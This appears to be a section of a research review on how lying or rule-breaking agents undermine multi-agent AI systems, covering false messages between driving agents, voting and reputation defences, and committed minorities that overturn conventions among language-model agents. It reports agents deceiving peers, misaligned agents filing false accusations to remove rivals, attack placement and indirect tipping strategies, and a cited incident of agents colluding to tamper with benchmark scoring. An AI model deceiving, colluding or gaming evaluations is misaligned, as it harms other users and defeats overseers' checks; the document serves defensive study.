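| Everyone cooperative | 67.1 | – | 29.1 | – |
| Selfish agent can't send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent can send messages | 45.6 | 103.7 | 8.9 | 37.7 |
| After the team retrains | 60.8 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

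The selfish agent more than doubled its reward once it could send messages. The researchers trained a separate network to translate messages back into what the sender had observed, and found that the selfish agent's messages were false while the others' were truthful. The misled teams also did worse than cooperative teams with no channel, which averaged 63.2 and 22.4, though those teams had no selfish member.

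As cheap-talk theory would predict, lying helped only when the agents competed for something. When the selfish agent had a separate area to explore, sending messages made no difference to its reward. The team recovered by retraining against one liar whose behaviour no longer changed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the liar could then adapt to the retrained team.

### Which lie does the most damage

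A false message does little harm if nothing depends on it when it arrives. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) tests an attacker that knows how a system works and alters some of the messages that one agent receives. The attacker chooses the agent, the messages and the timing by estimating where a small change would have the most effect.

Other work had already found that corrupted messages sharply cut performance in Traffic Junction. Here, on a road network with four junctions and up to 20 cars, sending false messages to one car at a time, in about half the time steps, raised average collisions per run from 0.14 to 18. An older method of choosing when to attack changed the targeted car's action every time, but it raised collisions only to 0.17 because it picked moments when the action hardly mattered. The new methods made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios.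 In a few cases, attacks improved performance, which showed that the agents had not been choosing the best actions beforehand.

Cars that used a learned code with only four possible messages were much harder to disrupt, with at most 0.67 collisions per run. But the attacker could never turn one valid message into another, because it could change a message by a distance of at most 1 and the valid messages were at least 2 apart. A lying sender would not have this limit, since it could choose any of the four messages.

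### False reports in plain English

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested false messages between cars that describe the road to one another in sentences. Four cars, each controlled by a language model, drove through 32 dangerous scenes in the simulator CARLA. The researchers then changed the messages, for example by inventing objects, omitting real ones, or reporting fog as clear weather.

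| | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Collisions with pedestrians | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.9 | 72.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| No messages | 34.7 | 55.7 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Some messages lost | 39.6 | 58.0 | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| False content | 30.3 | 42.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| False content, with defence | 51.3 | 62.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

False messages lowered the driving score below that of cars with no messages. Most of the loss came from unfinished routes, while collisions with vehicles barely rose. Lost messages caused far more collisions than false ones did, so the two failures cause different kinds of harm, which a single score would not show.

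The defence uses three language-model agents. The first looks for harmful or malicious content, the second compares each message with what the car's own cameras show, and the third compares senders with one another and with their own earlier messages. Each agent rates how suspicious a sender is from 1 to 5, and the car ignores senders whose average rating is above 2.5.

This defence recovered most of the lost score, but under favourable conditions. It ran on GPT-4.1, while the attacker used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The checks took about a second, but the simulator paused until every model had answered. Gao and colleagues say that driving requires answers within 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of the six models they tested was that fast. The defence was also poor at detecting true messages that an attacker had delayed or resent. Its F1 score, which falls when the defence misses bad senders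 or flags good ones, was 33% for these messages and 62% for false ones.

### Where the faulty agent sits

The damage a lying agent can do depends partly on how messages travel through a team. Lamport and colleagues show that if two loyal generals can communicate only through traitors, no method can guarantee that they will act together. If generals can sign their messages, a connected network of loyal generals is enough to guarantee it.

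The same reasoning applies to teams of LLM agents. In this invented example, each agent independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a faulty agent always spoils the work it handles.

| Team structure | Chance of a false result |
|---|---|
| Five agents in a chain, each building on the last one's work | 22.6% |
| Five agents report to a coordinator, which passes on the majority answer | 5.1% |
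| Five agents report directly to a reliable user, who takes the majority answer | 0.1% |

A chain fails if any agent in it is faulty. A coordinator protects the team from faulty workers, but not from its own faults. A majority vote among five agents is much less likely to fail, because three of them would have to fail at once. But if all five are copies of one model, the same misleading document might fool them all, and the vote would then add almost no protection.

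The SafeCoop cars had no coordinator, and each car judged the others' messages for itself. When an attacker sent false content under several forged identities, two other checks produced most of the improvement in the driving score, and adding a comparison between senders raised it only from 51.8 to 52.6. The checker's ability mattered more. In the same attack, GPT-4.1 identified false senders with an F1 score of 67%, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1-mini. A team that adds a weak model as a checker may therefore gain little.

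Faulty members need not be malicious, as the careless fishers in GovSim and the coding agents that broke their promises showed.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, designed a defence that doesn't need to identify the liar. It works in three steps:

1. During training, an agent learns to act on its own observations and a random selection of k honest messages.
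2. In use, it takes every possible set of k messages from those it has received and works out what it would do if it had only that set.
3. It chooses the action that the most sets lead to. If the action is a number, such as a speed, it takes the median.

Suppose an agent receives n messages, of which C are false, and each set of messages it considers gives one vote for an action. A set is clean if it contains no false messages. If the winning action has more votes than there are sets with a false message, at least one of those votes came from a clean set, so the agent might have chosen the same action from true messages alone. If the agent takes the median of the sets' actions instead, more than half the sets must be clean to guarantee that the result falls within the range of the clean sets' actions. This requires fewer than half the messages to be false.

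The table shows how many sets are clean when an agent receives eight messages.

| Messages per set | Number of sets | Clean with two liars | Clean with three liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 10 |

With two liars, sets of two messages are small enough, because 15 of the 28 possible sets are clean. With three liars, the agent has to consider one message at a time. Smaller sets protect against more liars, but the agent can combine less information.

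Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents collecting food and ten managing stock. When one or two agents sent false messages, agents using the method performed about as well as they did when none did. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. When three agents sent false messages, the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still beat the alternatives.

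The guarantee does not cover a danger that only one honest agent can see. Suppose one of the eight senders reports a cyclist behind a lorry, and the rest, including two liars, report a clear road. Only 7 of the 28 pairs include the warning, and the other 21 lead the car to drive on. Since only 13 pairs contain a liar, some of those 21 must be entirely honest, so the guarantee holds even though the car hits the cyclist. Voting therefore works best when honest agents see much the same things, but messages are often most useful when agents see different things.

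An attacker can also defeat the vote by posing as several agents. Assuming a limit on the number of liars gives little protection unless each agent has only one identity. Authentication helps enforce this, though it can't show which messages are true.

### Spreading reliance across channels

Agents that learn when to communicate may come to depend on a few partners. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% of the channels in a system called T2MAC carried nearly 70% of the communication. False messages on one of those channels could do much more damage than false messages elsewhere.

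To correct this, they train an opponent that can close channels between pairs of agents. The opponent is rewarded for making the team do worse while closing few channels, so it learns to find the channels the team depends on most. The team then trains with those channels closed and has to find other ways to share information.

The table gives T2MAC's success rates. The attacker had learned to send the most damaging messages it could.

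| | Traffic Junction, no attack (%) | Traffic Junction, attacked (%) | StarCraft battle, no attack (%) | StarCraft battle, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | 45.8 | 81.2 | 27.8 |
| Voting over subsets | 91.9 | 50.8 | 82.2 | 37.6 |
| Spreading reliance | 93.8 | 70.4 | 83.7 | 60.4 |

Spreading reliance roughly halved the damage in Traffic Junction and slightly improved results without an attack. Voting helped much less than in Sun and colleagues' tests, possibly because T2MAC agents choose whom to talk to, so each may receive too few overlapping messages for a useful vote.

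However, retraining does not guarantee protection. The team practises with missing messages, not false ones, so its success under attack shows only that the training partly carries over to false messages. Nearly 30% of attacked runs in Traffic Junction still failed. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* that defences of this kind tend to make systems more expensive to train and run.

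### Checking a message against what an agent can see

Supporters of explicit coordination can reply that agents can check messages against the sender's behaviour. A car that receives the message "I am stopping" can watch whether the sender slows down. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence based on what an agent has seen its neighbours do. TCAS can similarly reverse its advice if an aircraft is not moving as that aircraft's earlier message indicated.

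Such checks work when the evidence is visible in time. A car can't see whether another car's brakes are failing, and it can't check a promise to yield until the other car reaches the crossing. An agent's record of honesty doesn't guarantee that its next message is true either, because it can tell the truth until it has enough to gain from lying.

Messages are also hardest to check when they are most useful, because a report of a hidden cyclist helps only a car whose sensors can't detect the cyclist. At 50 km/h, a car that waits one second for its own sensors to confirm the danger travels another 14 metres.

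A car can instead slow down as soon as it receives an unconfirmed warning, then stop or speed up once its own sensors can check the road. If the warning is false, the car loses a few seconds. A message that the road is clear needs more proof, because acting on it could cause a crash if it is false. A liar can exploit this by sending one false warning after another, and if enough cars slow down or stop, they can block an ambulance as the stalled robotaxis did.

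## Agents that break or overturn conventions

Agents that follow a convention without exchanging messages cannot be deceived by false messages, but another agent can still harm them through its actions. A single agent can exploit the others' restraint, and a determined group can replace the convention.

### The driver who never yields

At a one-lane bridge, local drivers follow the rule that whoever arrives second yields. A driver who goes first gains 1, and a driver who yields loses 1. If neither yields, they crash and each loses 10.

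| | Driver B yields | Driver B goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A yields | 0 for both | A loses 1, B gains 1 |
| Driver A goes | A gains 1, B loses 1 | Both lose 10 |

Game theorists call the situation at the bridge the game of chicken. Each driver would rather the other gave way, so a driver can gain by breaking the rule. On a two-way road, by contrast, nobody gains by switching sides alone.

Drivers who keep the rule go first half the time and have an average payoff of 0. If one driver never yields, the others see that it isn't slowing down and brake, which is their safe fallback. Braking prevents a crash but lets that driver exploit the others' caution, gaining 1 at every bridge while whoever meets it loses 1.

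If drivers copy whatever pays best, exploitation spreads. Let x be the share of drivers who never yield. Each gains 1 from every driver who keeps the rule and loses 10 on meeting another like itself, for an average of

(1 − x) − 10x = 1 − 11x.

A driver who keeps the rule averages −x, and one who never yields averages 1 − 11x, so never yielding is the better choice until x reaches one in ten. At that point, two exploiters meet and crash at one bridge in 100, and all drivers, including exploiters, lose 0.1 on average.

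The danger of the game limits how far exploitation spreads. If a crash carried a penalty of 1,000, exploiters would stop spreading once they made up one in 1,000 drivers. A fishery has no such limit, because overfishing hurts the greedy agent no more than it hurts the others. In GovSim, a single greedy newcomer did lasting damage.

### Punishment and who pays for it

A driver could punish an exploiter by refusing to brake, but the crash would harm them both equally. Punishment therefore works better if it comes later, as a fine, a bad review or exclusion. As with lying, a fine deters an exploiter only if its average cost exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

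Someone still has to do the punishing, which takes effort and benefits everyone else. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, addressed this by rewarding agents for punishing whatever their group punishes. Their agents can zap one another with a beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts 10 points. Each agent learns in three ways at once:

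1. It sees a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did.
2. From this record, it trains a classifier, a program that predicts which behaviour the group will punish.
3. It earns a bonus for zapping agents whose behaviour the classifier flags, and a penalty twice as large for zapping anyone else.

In one game, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour, but each agent would rather eat than plant. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. With the classifier, groups came closer to planting one colour and earned more, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement came from better-aimed punishment.

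However, some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and zapped those that didn't, the classifier learned to classify planting blue as approved, and punishment then kept the group planting blue.

### Punishing honest agents by mistake

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning partway through training, because when it kept learning, the group's rewards rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that agents still occasionally zapped cooperative partners at random, and that the classifier learned from these accidents to recommend punishing cooperation.

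Newcomers are especially likely to be punished by mistake. Suppose 1,000 drivers include 20 exploiters who never yield and 50 well-meaning newcomers from a town where the uphill car goes first. An exploiter goes out of turn at half the bridges it crosses. A newcomer goes out of turn at a quarter of them, when it is travelling uphill and arrives second. If every driver crosses one bridge, the exploiters commit 10 breaches on average and the newcomers 12.5. A group that expelled drivers for a first breach would at first expel more newcomers than exploiters.

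The newcomer also learns from a fine that it has broken a rule. If one fine is enough for it to learn the rule, expelling drivers only on their third breach would remove the exploiters and keep the newcomers. A newcomer could also learn the rules from a public record before breaking any. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that cars could use such records to learn how driving customs differ between cities. In a second game, agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the full record.

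### False accusations

Lying becomes a problem again when agents punish based on one another's reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had language-model agents compete at marketing products, answering users' requests or fishing, and let them report rivals for breaking written norms. Half the agents in each group were misaligned. In the main test, the researchers made these agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three tasks.

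In the simplest version, a single report removed an agent from the game. In marketing and chatbot groups, honest agents were then removed almost as fast as misaligned ones, because the misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors, which no one had trained them to do. In the fishery, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfished also left fewer fish for them.

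The table compares five ways of handling reports in groups with these fine-tuned agents. A higher score means more of the removed agents had broken a norm, and a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small model check it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check it, and remove the accuser if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
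| Give more weight to accusers with a good record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing the accuser deters liars, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or that the checker misjudges. Among chatbots, it did worse than chance. The last method was the most reliable, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of task and misaligned agent. It gives each agent a reputation of

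(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 0.67. With k = 3, one rejected report halves this to 0.33, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover. It stays in the game throughout, so an honest mistake costs a newcomer influence but not its place. An agent that alternates true and false reports falls to 0.21 after three of each and 0.07 after ten, whereas without the growing penalties, and with true and false reports counting equally, it would stay above one half.

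### Opponents that don't mind losing

Sanctions deter agents that have something to lose, but some attackers only want to disrupt others. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) gave early evidence that they can do so through behaviour alone. In simulated contests between humanoid robots, an attacker trained against a fixed opponent learned to win with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. These movements put the opponent in situations where its training no longer helped, without the attacker sending messages or tampering with the opponent's sensors. One side had to lose each contest, and the opponent could not learn from its defeats, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could disrupt cooperative agents that keep learning.

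A *committed minority* is a subgroup that always follows one convention and never adapts to the majority. Newcomers that merely start with other habits can still adapt. Muralidharan and colleagues tested such newcomers by replacing four of the 12 agents in their contribution game with agents prompted to expect contributions half as large as the group's norm. When the group had played 20 rounds before the replacement, the gap between old and new members almost vanished within five more rounds. When the group had played only 10 rounds, some of the gap remained.

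### The naming game

Researchers study committed minorities with the naming game, in which agents try to agree on an arbitrary name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a version for language models:

1. The program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each picks a name, in this case a letter, from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
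3. If the names match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.
4. Each agent records both choices and the result in a memory that holds only its last few meetings.

The agents aren't told that they belong to a group. Once they all use the same name, the researchers add committed agents that always use a different name.

A driver who knew what every other driver did would have no reason to change sides until about half of them had, if the two sides were equally good. An agent in the naming game sees only its recent partners, so a chance run of committed ones can sway it. Suppose that each ordinary agent remembers its last three partners and uses whichever of two names at least two of them used. Let p be the committed share of the group, and q the chance that a random partner uses the new name. At least two of three partners use it with probability 3q² − 2q³. The new name therefore stops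 spreading where

q = p + (1 − p)(3q² − 2q³).

Unless everyone has already switched, this rearranges to

p = q(1 − 2q) / (1 + q(1 − 2q)).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/9 when q is one quarter. If 10% of the group is committed, the new name stalls when about 7% of the ordinary agents are using it. If more than one ninth (about 11%) is committed, the new name can't stall, and the whole group switches.

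The threshold depends on how many partners agents remember. It rises to about 16.5% if they remember five, but if they remember only one, any committed minority eventually wins, because ordinary agents keep picking up the new name and committed agents never give it up.

### Tipping points in people and language models

People played a similar game in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Ten groups of 20 people earned money for agreeing on a name, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. The researchers then sent in confederates to push for a different name. Minorities below 25% of the group failed, while those that reached that size consistently overturned the convention. The 25% figure is approximate because each confederate made up 5% of a group.

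Flint Ashery and colleagues found a much wider range among language models. They first let groups of 24 agents, none of them committed, choose from ten letters. Every group agreed on one letter. With three of the four models, the groups agreed within about 30 plays per agent. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents had no such preference. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose between Q and M almost equally often. After two failed meetings in which it had played M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time. When it had played Q and then M, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but Llama did so only 45% of the time. Differences like this built up as agents met, so groups settled on M more often than on Q. Testing one agent alone would therefore not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

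This collective bias also affected how easily a minority could overturn a convention. Committed agents making up 2% of the group, or one agent in 48, were enough to make Llama 3 70B agents abandon the less favoured letter. Overturning the favoured letter among Llama 2 70B agents took 67%, a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the wide variation between them is more useful than any single threshold.

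Critics have argued that such results can't be told apart from data leakage, because the models may have seen the naming game in training and be reproducing its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the collective bias, which appeared even when individual agents started out unbiased. That answers the charge that the outcome was trivial, but training data may still have shaped how the agents played. For safety, the cause matters less than whether deployed agents behave the same way.

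### Memory and connections

In both experiments, any member could meet any other, which is rare in practice. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports an experiment with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in fixed networks, where each agent had three neighbours. In well-mixed networks, agents with longer memories took longer to settle. In tightly clustered networks, agents with longer memories settled sooner, but on several local names instead of one. Agents that linked the clusters matched their partners less often. On a road network, these agents would be the cars that regularly drive between towns with different rules.

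The agents' choices closely fitted a simple rule in which each agent expects its next partner to do what recent partners did and chooses the best reply to that. The threshold calculation above relies on much the same rule.

An attacker can also choose where to place its agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using earlier data on how four models choose between two words after every possible history. In the network where the number of neighbours varied most, half the agents had four or five, while a few had up to 100.

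| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed to tip the group |
|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% |
| Random agents | 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% |

Attacking the best-connected agents takes the least effort, but there are so few of them that an operator could check each one closely. For most of the models, conventions were easier to overturn in networks than in groups where any two agents could meet, so tests on fully mixed groups may make a convention look more secure than it is.

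### Reaching a convention in two steps

A committed minority too small to change a group's convention directly may still be able to change it in two steps. Suppose it takes 40% of the group to move the rest from convention A to B, but only 10% to move them from A to C and 15% to move them from C to B. A minority of 15% could then move the group to B by promoting C until everyone had adopted it and then switching to B.

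Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found routes of this kind by calculating the threshold between every pair of names in several sets, for four small open-weight models. The thresholds depended heavily on direction. In one DeepSeek model, a 3% minority could move the group from one emotion word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Such differences can make an indirect route easier, though fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate name needed a smaller total share than the direct route.

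Sometimes the attackers don't need the group to fully adopt the intermediate name. In one case with a Qwen model, 14% of agents could overturn the old name by promoting an intermediate one long enough to unsettle it, then switching to their real target. Promoting the target directly would have required 17%. The group kept the old name if the attackers switched too early and settled on the intermediate one if they switched too late. Making another name available could also lower the share of attackers needed, even if nobody promoted it. A designer who tests a convention only against its most obvious rival could miss all of these weaknesses.

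### From names to safety rules

Using the wrong name in the naming game loses a few points, while driving on the wrong side of the road causes a crash. A 12% minority of committed left-keepers would exceed the threshold in the three-partner example, but each would crash in 88% of its meetings, and 21% of all meetings would be crashes from the start. The attackers would wreck their cars long before they changed anyone's habits. For rules like this, the naming game overstates the risk that a minority will take over, and it does not model attackers who are content to cause crashes.

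Designers can also write such a rule into the agents' code. Ordinary agents are then as committed as the attackers, and no minority can make them switch conventions. But they can't follow a legitimate change until someone updates their code.

The naming game is closer to conventions that an agent can break repeatedly without immediate harm, such as how much to fish, what price to charge or which warnings to ignore, but its thresholds may not carry over even to these. Flint and colleagues studied only names with equal payoffs, whereas a fisher who takes more than its share earns more, which could make restraint easier to overturn than a name. On the other hand, committed agents in the naming game are anonymous, so nobody can punish or avoid them, while in a fishery where all catches are public, others can identify and exclude agents that keep overfishing.

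### Tipping a group out of a bad convention

The same mechanism can free a group from a harmful convention. The agents that punished one another into planting blue berries would all have been better off with red or green, but none could gain by changing alone. A few agents committed to planting red might have shifted the group to red, though Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test this. Groups of AI agents can also settle into worse habits. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were being tested on, which led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

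Flint and colleagues suggest that defenders could steer a group towards a safer convention through an intermediate one. They cite research that asked whether an intermediate practice could help people in Somalia abandon female genital cutting. The risk is that the intermediate practice becomes entrenched, as the third name did when agents promoted it for too long.

Tipping can move a group to a worse convention as easily as to a better one, so its value depends on who controls the committed agents. Tipping also causes mismatches until the group has switched. If each mismatch causes a crash, as on a road, it is safer to announce a date for everyone to switch at once, but every driver must receive the announcement and believe it.
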